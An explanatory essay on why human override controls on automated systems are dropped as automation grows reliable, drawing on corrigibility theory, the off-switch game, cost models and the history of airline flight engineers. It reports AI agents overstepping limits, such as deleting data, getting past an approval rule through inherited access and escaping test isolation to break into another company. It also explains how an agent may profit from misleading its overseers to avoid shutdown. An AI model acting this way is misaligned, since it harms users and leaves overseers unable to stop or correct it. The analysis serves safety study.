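# Why human override controls disappear once automation becomes reliable, and what has kept them

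## What is an override control, and what does it cost?

An override control is any means by which a person can stop, block, correct or replace what an automated system is doing. One example is the approval prompt in Claude Code, an AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to take actions for its user) from the company Anthropic that writes and runs software. Until August 2026, by default, it asked most subscribers for approval before running any command or changing any file. The user looked at the proposed step, clicked "approve", and soon saw the next one. Over time, people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share of requests they approve at 97%.

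Overrides are far older than AI. Escalators have red stop buttons, cars have steering wheels, and refineries have manual shutdowns. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces legal requirements for such controls back to 1893, when the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. People use these controls less as automation improves, but the controls still require space, wages and time, and eventually someone proposes removing them.

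### Kinds of override and what they need

A stop control halts the system. An escalator's stop button is easy to use because the danger is visible and anyone present may press it, without training. Stopping software is harder because the order to stop needs a path to the machine that does not run through the software itself. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which classifies 695 publicly reported incidents, describes how an agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw began deleting a Meta director's Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it kept deleting until she reached her computer and killed the process there. By then, more than 200 emails were beyond recovery. The paper also notes that an agent weighs prohibitions users type in beforehand against its other instructions, whereas a real barrier would leave it no choice. *The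 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the underlying system.

A takeover control lets a person do the task instead of the system. Examples include a steering wheel and the feature in OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, that lets the user take over the browser. Taking over is harder for the person than stopping the system, because they have to be able to do the job and quickly work out what state it is in. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which examined 22 agent systems, also raises the problem of what to do with an action already under way. The system might abort at once or finish the current step, and somebody has to design a safe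 way to roll back what it has just done.

An approval prompt is a request that a person allow an action before the system takes it. The prompt has to come before the step that matters. In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after a request worded as routine administration, with no approval prompt before the export. The person answering also needs something to judge by. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) asks that reviewers see the evidence and how uncertain the machine is, have more time than a competent person would need, and form their own view before seeing the machine's recommendation. Few prompts in everyday products come close to meeting these conditions.

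Undo reverses an action, and it works only if the action left behind whatever is needed to reverse it. While clearing a single project's cache, Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that skips the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that undo cannot be added later as an interface feature, because it depends on which operations the designers let the agent perform.

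The last kind of override control is the manual fallback, which consists of the equipment, staff and procedures for running the operation without the automation. For example, a hospital has one if it can keep admitting patients with paper charts when its record system fails. A manual fallback needs more preparation than any other kind, because the hospital must have the forms in stock and nurses who know how to fill them in before the system fails.

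Whether an override control works depends on the person using it as much as on the mechanism. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power (can change what happens), epistemic access (knows enough about the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Someone who sees the danger and has the button but doesn't care to press it lacks the right intentions.

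Perez also considers whether anyone has the authority to intervene, which engineers tend to leave out. He had two language models from different companies code some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody and nothing stopped the system. The database collects cases in which something went wrong, so it seldom includes stops that worked in time, and the 80% shouldn't be read as a failure rate for overrides. The more useful finding is that, where a stop had been possible, what was missing varied with the harm. In cases of deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scoring, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear right to use it, while with vehicles and robots the means to stop was itself mostly missing.

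### Four costs

Some override controls take up space and add weight. In a car whose software does all the driving, a steering wheel, its column and pedals leave less room in the cabin, and the car carries their weight on every trip.

Others cost money, mostly for trained people but also for equipment. The hospital with the paper charts pays for nurses' training hours even if the record system never fails. Ghanem lists scheduled practice without the machine's help as one of the conditions for competent review, which means paying people to do work that the automation would have done faster.

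Latency is the delay that a check or control adds before an action takes effect. Ghanem notes that a human approval step holds up an automated security system that can patch a flaw in seconds. Automated checks also add latency, but less of it. To replace the approval prompt, Anthropic uses a second AI model that screens the agent's actions. The company lets ordinary edits inside the user's project skip this screening so that routine coding isn't delayed.

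Delays reduce throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time. The loss depends heavily on whether anyone is there to answer. Forty prompts at fifteen seconds each take ten minutes of a programmer's time, but a single prompt that appears just after she goes home can stop the work until morning. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that users who are asked every time cannot start a large task and walk away. The company reports that, among its business customers, people who use the automatic check ship about 25% more pull requests, the bundles of code changes that programmers submit for review. These customers chose the new mode, though, and may have been busier to begin with, and a count of pull requests does not measure the value of the changes. An increase in output is still plausible. *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 analysis, warns more generally that oversight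 can undermine an agent's ability to work by itself, which is what makes it worth having.

A stop button slows nothing down until somebody presses it, whereas an approval prompt slows every step, including the thousands where nothing is wrong. Stop controls can also cause spurious trips, which are shutdowns triggered when nothing dangerous is happening. The plant loses output for no benefit, and sometimes the stop itself does harm. For example, an escalator that halts without warning can injure its riders.

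### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers say a person is *in the loop* if they approve each action before it happens, *on the loop* if they watch the system act and can step in, and *out of the loop* if they hear about the actions afterwards or never. Ghanem argues that most disputes about "human oversight" are about whether the speaker means in or on the loop. A person in the loop needs to understand the one action they are approving, while a person on the loop needs to understand the whole process. For the person on the loop, Ghanem's scheme also requires someone to decide beforehand which actions the system may take without asking, limited to those that are easy to reverse or that an independent check can verify.

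Whether a person is in the loop, on it or out of it depends more on the action than on the product. *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, a 2026 proposal for governing AI systems that act through robots, offers five settings: approval for everything, approval only when the risk is high, the power to interrupt, the power to take over, and review after the event. Under the second setting, a person is in the loop for the few high-risk actions and on it, or out of it, for the rest. Similarly, a programmer who approves an agent's plan in the morning and reads the finished code at five o'clock is in the loop when approving the plan and out of it while the agent works.

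### Corrigibility

An escalator cannot object to its stop button. An AI system capable of planning might, and this possibility has its own literature. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite the incentives that a rational agent has by default to resist. They ask at least four things of it:

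- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new system it builds.

An agent can have an incentive to resist shutdown without fearing death, because resisting can raise its expected score. Soares and colleagues study an agent that maximises expected utility, the average score it can expect over the possible outcomes. It gets one score for doing its task if nobody presses the shutdown button, and another for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the finished task is worth 100, an obedient shutdown is worth 20, and there is an even chance of a press. Behaving normally then brings 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 ×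 20 = 60. If the agent can cut the chance of a press to one in ten by misleading its programmers, and doing so lowers the task's value to 90, it expects 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83, so it misleads them. Making shutdown worth more than the task creates the opposite incentive. If shutdown is worth 200, normal behaviour brings 150, but an agent that lowers the task's value to 90 by provoking a press nine times in ten gets 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 200 = 189, so it might behave alarmingly on purpose.

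Setting both outcomes at 100 removes the two incentives in this small example. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both failures. In 2015 they knew of no scoring rule that also met their other conditions, one of which was that the agent should build only successors that obey shutdown commands too.

An override control gives a person a way to send a correction to a system. Corrigibility is the system's disposition to let that correction take effect. Either can exist without the other. The Gmail deletions look like a fault in the control, and the system may not have resisted at all. In the opposite case, the stop button itself works but the agent has found a way around it, and Perez thinks there is already a precedent. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test meant to keep them isolated found a way to communicate and got onto the internet, and 700 of them broke into the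 systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own defences stopped them before anyone there knew where they came from.

Perez concludes that safeguards should sit outside the agent and not depend on its cooperation. Soares and colleagues argue that it is unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, since a clever enough one may find a gap in the safeguards. Perez's argument is stronger for the products now on sale, because a company can install an outside channel today and test it. It weakens as agents become more capable, because they are more likely to find such a gap.

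### How overrides are lost

The most obvious way to lose an override is to remove it, as when a carmaker leaves out the steering wheel or a software company retires a prompt. Feng and colleagues want regulators to protect controls such as interruption and takeover, even though users like them, because developers might otherwise drop them for convenience, under market pressure, or because an A/B test favoured the version without them. They warn that this could happen but don't measure how often it does. Removing a control at least involves a decision that others can find and dispute.

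A bypass leaves the control in place but disables it, temporarily or for good, so that work can continue. According to Anthropic's 2026 figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks. A bypass can also happen without anyone choosing it. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it get past a rule, still in force, that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

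An override can also remain in working order without anyone being able to make good use of it. Sometimes there is too little time to act. A coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted the production database and every backup of it in roughly nine seconds. In other cases, people have time but don't use the control. Early on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes, and some tried to help, but none pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Takeover controls and manual fallbacks carry the added risk that people have lost the skill to use them through lack of practice, and an inspector who checks only that the equipment is present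 and working will not notice.

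## Why does better automation make overrides look wasteful?

An override control costs roughly the same every year, while its expected benefit shrinks as the automation improves. Let p be the yearly rate of failures that a person could correct, s the chance that the person succeeds, L the loss avoided if they do, and c the yearly cost of the control. The control is worth keeping when

p × s × L > c.

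Dividing both sides by s × L gives the break-even failure rate, c/(sL). If failures are rarer than that, the control costs more than it is expected to save.

Suppose a plant spends $100,000 a year on its override, mostly on wages and training. A failure would cost $50 million, and the person on duty has an even chance of preventing it. The override breaks even at 100,000 / (0.5 × 50,000,000) = 0.004 failures a year, or one in 250 years. If the automation fails once in 20 years, the override saves an expected $1.25 million a year, over twelve times its cost. If the automation fails once in 1,000 years, the expected saving is only $25,000 a year, a quarter of the cost, even though the person is just as skilled and the accident would be just as large.

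It is hard to tell from the plant's accounts which case applies. Even at one failure every 20 years, when the control is well worth its cost, the accounts show $100,000 spent and no return in about 19 years out of 20.

Sometimes the control is a waste. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a company that sells automated tax advice. Its directors might now need human specialists to double-check the software's updates, but he argues that they could stop once the software outperforms the specialists, just as nobody expects an accountant to redo a pocket calculator's sums by hand. He is right about calculators, but software can outperform a specialist on average while her checks still break even. She is worth paying if she catches enough of the software's mistakes, even if she makes more mistakes than it does. Even a brilliant specialist isn't worth paying as a check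 if she goes wrong on the same tax returns as the software.

Because p counts failures per year, it depends on how much work the system does and is not the same as the error rate that a software vendor advertises. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI tools triple the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

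### Who bears the loss

Suppose the company that owns the plant is worth only $10 million. A $50 million accident would bankrupt it, and victims, insurers and taxpayers would bear the other $40 million. The company therefore counts only a fifth of the loss, and its break-even failure rate rises from 0.004 a year to 100,000 / (0.5 × 10,000,000) = 0.02, or one failure in 50 years. If the true rate is between the two, the company gains by removing a control that is worth keeping for society as a whole. At a rate of 0.01, for example, removing it leaves the company $50,000 a year better off on average and everyone else $200,000 a year worse off.

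*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy around a similar gap. In its model, human checking of an AI system's work is affordable only when it costs less than the firm's "verification budget", the most the firm will pay for safety. A firm can still rationally deploy unchecked systems, because it keeps the gains and shares the losses from rare disasters with everyone else. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would raise the budget by making the firm pay for more of the harm.

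Interests can also differ within a company, since the employee who does the checking rarely has as much at stake as the employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI system, or pass it on and check the result. As in the break-even model, her gain from checking is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that she notices, times what a correction is worth to her, minus the effort. In the paper's illustrative figures, the employer has nearly twice as much at stake in the task as she does and gives her effort only 30% of the weight she gives it. With both of her skill settings at 0.5, the formulas imply that she stops checking once the AI is right 87.5% of the time, when it still gets one task in eight wrong. Her employer would want at least some checking until accuracy reached about 98%. In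 this model she is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI, so telling her to be more careful would not change whether checking is worth her effort.

### When the person becomes less able to help

The break-even rate also rises to 0.02 if the company bears the whole loss but s falls from 0.5 to 0.1, as it may when people seldom practise using the control. At a failure rate of 0.01, it then saves $50,000 a year but costs $100,000, so removing it looks sensible from everyone's point of view.

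A third choice is to restore the skill. Bringing s back to 0.5 would raise the expected saving to $250,000, so the company could spend up to $150,000 a year on extra training and still do better than by removing the control. A manager who only compares keeping the control as it is with removing it will miss this option. If the company bears a fifth of the loss and also lets the skill decay, its break-even rate reaches 0.1, and it would drop the control even if it expected a failure every eleven years.

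### When a rival goes first

Competition can lead firms to drop a control even when it saves them more than it costs. Suppose two firms each bear all of their own losses and face a failure rate of 0.01. The control saves each firm $250,000 a year and costs $100,000, a net gain of $150,000. But a firm without the control can work faster or charge less, so it takes business worth $200,000 a year in profit from a rival that still has it. The table shows each firm's yearly result, in thousands of dollars, compared with a market in which both have dropped the control.

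| | Firm B keeps its control | Firm B drops its control |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its control** | A: +150, B: +150 | A: −50, B: +200 |
| **Firm A drops its control** | A: +200, B: −50 | A: 0, B: 0 |

A does better by dropping its control whether B keeps its own (200 against 150) or drops it (0 against −50). B faces the same choice, so both drop their controls and each ends up $150,000 a year worse off than if both had kept them. For a firm whose rival has already dropped its control, the lost business is in effect part of the cost of keeping its own, which raises the break-even rate from 0.004 to 0.012.

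The trap exists only if enough business moves to the firm without a control. If that firm gained only $100,000, each firm would do best to keep its control whatever the other did. Customers who cared about safety might even move to the firm that kept its control. Where the trap exists, both firms would welcome a rule that bound them equally, but a company that pushes its losses onto outsiders would be worse off under such a rule.

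### Paying people to watch a system that is nearly always right

The cost c may not stay fixed either. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that paying a person to stay attentive becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, says a rational manager may respond by delaying the better system, accepting occasional failures with nobody checking, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

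Suppose an employer cannot see how hard workers are checking an AI's output, and pays them a bonus for every item that turns out correct. Checking an item takes a dollar's worth of effort and always reveals an error if there is one. Checking increases a worker's pay only when the AI was wrong, so if the AI errs on one item in 20, the bonus must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If it errs on one in 1,000, the bonus must be at least $1,000, and the employer pays it on almost every item, because almost every item is correct.

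Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any such linear scheme, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to one over the AI's error rate. More sophisticated schemes might slow this growth, but none that depends on accuracy alone can stop it. If the whole $100,000 cost of the plant's override were pay of this kind, set when the automation failed once in 20 years, the override would break even at about 0.014 failures a year instead of 0.004, because the pay would rise as the savings fell.

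The paper's remedy is to plant errors. If the employer puts a known mistake in one item in 20 and pays $20 for each one caught, checking earns the worker an expected $1 per item, no matter how good the AI becomes. Workers must not be able to tell the planted errors from real ones, and the employer must know the right answers in advance. Both conditions are easier to meet in image labeling, which is close to the paper's main application, than in supervising a running industrial plant, where a deliberate fault could do real damage.

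Better pay does not solve every problem with checking. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, *Flow-by-Flow* notes, so checking very accurate output can take more effort per error found. Delay also raises the cost of checking, which Catalini and colleagues set equal to the checker's wage times the time it takes for the truth to come out, divided by the checker's experience. A faulty line of code may fail in milliseconds, while a bad investment can take years to show. Experienced people judge such cases sooner but earn more, so expert checking becomes more expensive if their pay rises faster than their speed.

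### The off-switch game

The break-even model takes p and L as given. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) derives an override's value from the machine's uncertainty about what people want. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U is negative if the action would do harm. It can act immediately, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is good for the human but does not know U exactly.

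Without the human's answer, the robot can only go by the average. It acts if the average value of U, written E[U], is positive, and otherwise switches itself off, which yields max(E[U], 0). If it waits for a rational human, every good action goes ahead and every harmful one is stopped, which yields E[max(U, 0)]. The value of the override is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot's expected gain from leaving the off switch working is never negative, because free information cannot hurt someone who uses it well. The gain is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether its action would be good or harmful. The agents that Soares and colleagues studied had fixed goals and could at best be made indifferent to the shutdown button. The uncertain robot has a reason to leave the switch working, because it can learn about its own goal from a press.

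The override's value falls quickly as the uncertainty shrinks. Suppose that U follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1. If its standard deviation is also 1, the action is harmful about 16% of the time and the harm then averages 0.53, so the override is worth 0.16 × 0.53, or about 0.083. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the action is harmful only 2.3% of the time and the harm averages 0.19, so the override is worth about 0.004. Halving the standard deviation removes 95% of the override's value. These values are the p × L of the break-even model, assuming that the person never fails and the control has no downside. If waiting did even 0.01 of harm, the override would be worth keeping in the first case but not in the second.

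All this assumes that the human presses the switch exactly when the action is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the counterexample of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They also model a person who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. The override's value then has two parts: a gain that depends on how closely the person's choices follow U, the action's actual value to them, and a loss from overruling the robot's best guess. If the person's choices were unrelated to U, only the loss would remain.

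Suppose, more crudely, that the person gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate, whatever the stakes. With a standard deviation of 1, waiting for the answer is worthwhile if they are wrong less than about 7% of the time. That limit drops to 0.4% with a standard deviation of 0.5. A supervisor whose error rate stays the same can therefore go from being useful to doing net harm as the standard deviation falls.

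Designers could keep the override valuable by making the robot less certain, but this can also make the robot less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a very uncertain robot defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful, while one that is too certain, and knows that the human is irrational, has less reason to allow a shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss in usefulness is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. They recommend that the robot's uncertainty be accurate. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the robot believes it is 0.5, it will value the override at a twentieth of what it should. A company that is overconfident about its product will undervalue the override in the same way.

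The game covers a single decision, and the human's answer is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. But an override can be valuable even if the robot knows exactly what people want, because the human may know a fact about the situation that the robot does not.

### Drift towards the boundary

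A company can lose an override without anyone estimating p, s or L. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how this can happen. It models work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the company fails economically, beyond the second the workload is more than people will accept, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers move away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff move away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. They discover these cheaper and easier ways through daily variations in how they work. Both pressures push work towards the third boundary, and people may not know where it is until they cross it.

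His example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies had routinely overloaded their vehicles, and managers had allowed too many passengers and pressed the crew for time. Each was trying to run their own part of the business cheaply, and none could see the whole. He argues that if one slip had not set off the accident, another would have later.

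Backup protections make the drift harder to notice, because when one of several stops working, nothing happens. They also make each protection look dispensable. Suppose that a plant has a fault six times in 1,000 years, that two departments each run an override with a 50% chance of catching it, and that the costs are as before. Each department reasons that the other would catch half of the faults anyway, so its own control saves only $75,000 a year and costs $100,000. When the first department removes its control, the plant's total yearly cost, including expected losses, falls from $275,000 to $250,000. If the second department, unaware of this, follows the same reasoning and removes its control too, the total rises to $300,000.

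Rasmussen thinks safety campaigns can counter the pressure to cut costs, but only while they continue, because that pressure never stops. Adding a wider safety margin may not help much, since people tend to adapt and use it up. He has more hope for showing people where the boundary of safe operation is and letting them practise near it. His account explains past accidents better than it predicts new ones, since it gives no rate of drift and no way to tell a company near the boundary from one that has simply become efficient. It does explain why a company whose managers all care about safety can still end up without a working override.

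### What the model leaves out

The break-even formula includes the accidents a person prevents but not the ones they cause. If a mistaken intervention happens once every ten years and costs $1 million, it adds $100,000 to the plant's annual costs and doubles the break-even rate to 0.008. For some controls, the risk of mistaken intervention is the best argument for removal.

The formula also treats s as a fixed number, but the person's usefulness depends on how well they do in the cases where the automation fails. Ghanem adds a covariance term, which measures how much the system and its checker tend to go wrong together. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard. The automation fails in 1% of the easy cases and 9% of the hard ones, and the person misses 10% of failures in the easy cases and 90% in the hard ones. Averaged over all cases, the person appears to catch half of the failures.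 In fact they catch 18%, because most failures occur in the hard cases. Using 18% for s raises the plant's break-even rate from 0.004 to 0.011. Ghanem expects the problem to be worse when one AI model checks another with similar training. He would keep a human power to halt the system as a last resort, in case all the automatic checks are compromised at once.

Removal can also be hard to reverse. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a proposal from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, lists four consequences that standard return-on-investment calculations omit: lost know-how, less capacity to recover from failures, the expense of bringing people back if regulators later require them, and lost public trust. These can outweigh a small saving. At a failure rate of 0.003, the plant gains only $25,000 a year by removing its override. If it has a one-in-ten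 chance of having to reinstate the control for $1 million, the expected cost is $100,000, which equals four years of savings. The proposal also warns of "automation debt", which builds up when a company automates a process one step at a time and each step looks safe alone. It flags a process when automated steps make up 80% of the working time and no regulation requires a person anywhere in it. The laboratory's own staff supplied the proposal's scores and weights, so they are better treated as a checklist than as measurements.

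Finally, even a correctly estimated p doesn't show how unevenly failures are spread. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, and that the best policy was to automate the confident cases and give the uncertain ones to people. Suppose the plant's failure rate is 0.002, so an override covering every hour of operation saves $50,000 a year but costs $100,000. If four-fifths of the failures occur during start-ups and storms, which take up a tenth of the hours, an override staffed only for those hours saves $40,000. If it costs $10,000, it is worth keeping.

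## Why did airliners lose the flight engineer but keep the second pilot?

Many airliners of the 1960s and 1970s carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the captain and copilot and ran the fuel, electrical, hydraulic and cabin-pressure systems from a side-facing panel. All three were part of the aircraft's manual fallback, and the airline had to pay and seat them on every flight, including the great majority on which nothing went wrong. Automation took over most of the engineer's work, and by the end of the 1980s even new jumbo jets had no flight engineer. Automation can also fly the long middle part of a flight, yet European rules still require two pilots on every jet airliner. Regulators have asked much the same question about both jobs, whether flights would be as safe without them, and have answered yes for the flight engineer and no for the second pilot.

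### From flying mechanic to systems operator

*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the flight engineer's post to 1933, when Pan American started carrying mechanics to make repairs in flight or at remote airfields. After a series of accidents to four-engined aircraft, a US rule of 1948 required a flight engineer on every airliner certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds, including types already in service. Most airlines objected that domestic flights no longer needed any of the engineer's old duties, which included making repairs, controlling engine power and monitoring fuel.

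In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, replaced the weight limit with a workload test. Manufacturers now had to show that their proposed crew was large enough to operate the aircraft safely, given each person's workload and how easily they could reach the controls. The Douglas DC-9 passed that year with two pilots. Douglas had put all the flight controls within reach of either pilot and all the indicators within view of both, and had simplified the underlying systems.

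Later models automated more of the work. On the DC-9-80, the FAA counted ten changes that reduced workload. Nine eliminated tasks, and the tenth combined the autopilot, automatic throttle and related equipment in one digital system. Boeing said the automation on its planned 757 and 767 would run and monitor the aircraft's systems more reliably than a third person could.

Pilots' unions resisted two-pilot crews for more than a decade. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but union opposition forced United Airlines to fly it with three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. When the airline Wien cut its 737 crews to two in 1977, its pilots went on strike, and a presidential board settled the dispute two years later. Eastern Air Lines agreed to keep a third crew member on the 757. Boeing planned to equip its first 767s for three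 people and to have the two-pilot version certified seven months after the three-person one.

### The 1981 task force

The dispute escalated in August 1980, when the FAA approved the DC-9-80 to fly with two pilots and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a leading US pilots' union, objected. In March 1981 President Reagan gave three people 120 days to review the decision and advise on Boeing's upcoming jets. They were John McLucas, the chairman and a former head of the FAA; Fred Drinkwater, head of aircraft operations at a NASA research centre; and Howard Leaf, an air force general. The three held ten days of hearings, rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights, and had outside experts reanalyse the accident records.

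Most of those who wanted a third crew member argued that he gave an extra margin of safety when the workload was high, not that two-pilot aircraft were unsafe. He could look out for other aircraft, catch mistakes, deal with interruptions and help if a pilot collapsed. They also expected the new automation to fail more often than its makers promised, and pointed out that airlines could legally dispatch an aircraft with some of it out of order. ALPA conceded that the third crew member might eventually become unnecessary.

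The manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had left the third crew member with too little to do, and that a bored colleague is a distraction. They added that the third crew member couldn't see much out of the window. If a flight engineer collapsed, a pilot might have to leave his own seat to work the engineer's panel, whereas if one pilot collapsed in a two-pilot cockpit, the other could reach everything. They also thought it better to keep interruptions out of the cockpit than to add someone to handle them.

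McLucas and his colleagues accepted that both sides had money at stake and were sincere about safety. They also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to, which is a reason to be careful with pilots' opinions on either side.

Two-pilot jets were already common by then, making about 42% of scheduled passenger departures in the US in 1980. The country's certified airlines had no fatal passenger accident that year. The task force also analysed 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. It classed 74 of them as crew-related, meaning that official investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

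| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the first row showed a statistically significant difference, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of it. The last row favours the larger crew. The task force gave more weight to rates per departure, since most accidents happen near airports, but it warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of these figures. Investigators had recorded what happened in each accident but not why, and none had considered crew size as a cause.

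The task force (McLucas and colleagues) was just as wary of other people's statistics. Boeing had claimed a clear advantage for two-person crews. The task force found no serious fault in Boeing's data, but saw no sign that crew size had mattered in most of the crew-related accidents. ALPA had made three-person crews look better by adding turboprops, which had more accidents, to the two-person group. An earlier FAA study had also favoured two-person crews, but the advantage disappeared when the task force applied the FAA's own criteria consistently, which excluded 50 accidents.

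Voluntary reports of less serious incidents gave mixed evidence on whether a third crew member made flights safer. Two-person crews seem to have reported straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. In 37% of the near misses that three-person crews spotted in time to react, the third crew member saw the other aircraft first. But three-person crews also reported more near misses per departure.

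The task force concluded unanimously that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It thought the same of the 757 and 767 as designed, subject to certification tests, and assumed that airlines would provide relief crews on flights longer than about eight hours. Instead of a third crew member, it recommended collision-avoidance equipment, fewer interruptions, and training to recognise when a colleague is no longer fit to fly.

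The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true two-person rate per departure could have been anywhere from half the three-person rate to about 1.4 times it, and differences between the aircraft add further uncertainty. A third crew member could therefore have prevented about a quarter of these accidents, even though the difference in rates was not statistically significant.

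Even that might not have covered the cost of a flight engineer. If an engineer cost $200 per flight (an invented figure), preventing a quarter of the 1.46 accidents per million departures would cost roughly $550 million for each accident prevented, since that is one accident in about 2.7 million flights. Many of the accidents counted killed nobody. The task force made no such calculation and did not estimate what airlines would save in wages, because the president had asked only about safety.

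### Flying the cruise with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers now propose that one pilot fly the cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement known as extended minimum-crew operations. Both pilots would be at the controls for takeoff and landing, much as a plant might have operators at its override controls only during start-ups and storms. The arrangement is meant to reduce the number of pilots needed on long-haul flights, which often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting.

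European rules already let a pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. Under the proposal the resting pilot would leave the cockpit, and the other would fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the idea for the EU's regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They asked whether it offers an equivalent level of safety, meaning that it is as safe as the arrangement it would replace. The project surveyed pilots, reviewed earlier research and ran two sets of experiments, one on sleep and fatigue in an Airbus A320 simulator and one on emergencies and equipment failures in an A350 simulator.

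Pilots found it hard to stay alert alone. In the A320 simulator, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the solo segment, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. If a lone pilot falls asleep or collapses, another person or an instrument has to detect it. In a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation, detection took between 30 seconds and four minutes, with an average of 90 seconds. A pilot in the next seat can see closing eyes, sweating or an illogical input, and can ask what is wrong. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that matched this. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes but would probably notice later than a second pilot would, and cargo flights may have no attendant.

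The other pilot then has to wake up, and earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 experiment found no effect of grogginess on performance, but few crews took part, and the sleeper was already awake and back in the cockpit when the simulated engine fire began. Crews did say that it was difficult to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. In the A350 simulator, most found it hard to follow the rule that a newly woken pilot must wait before helping, especially if that pilot was the captain.

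After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within that time. The pilot left at the controls must also stay strapped in while the other sleeps, and healthy pilots go, on average, only a little more than two hours between toilet visits.

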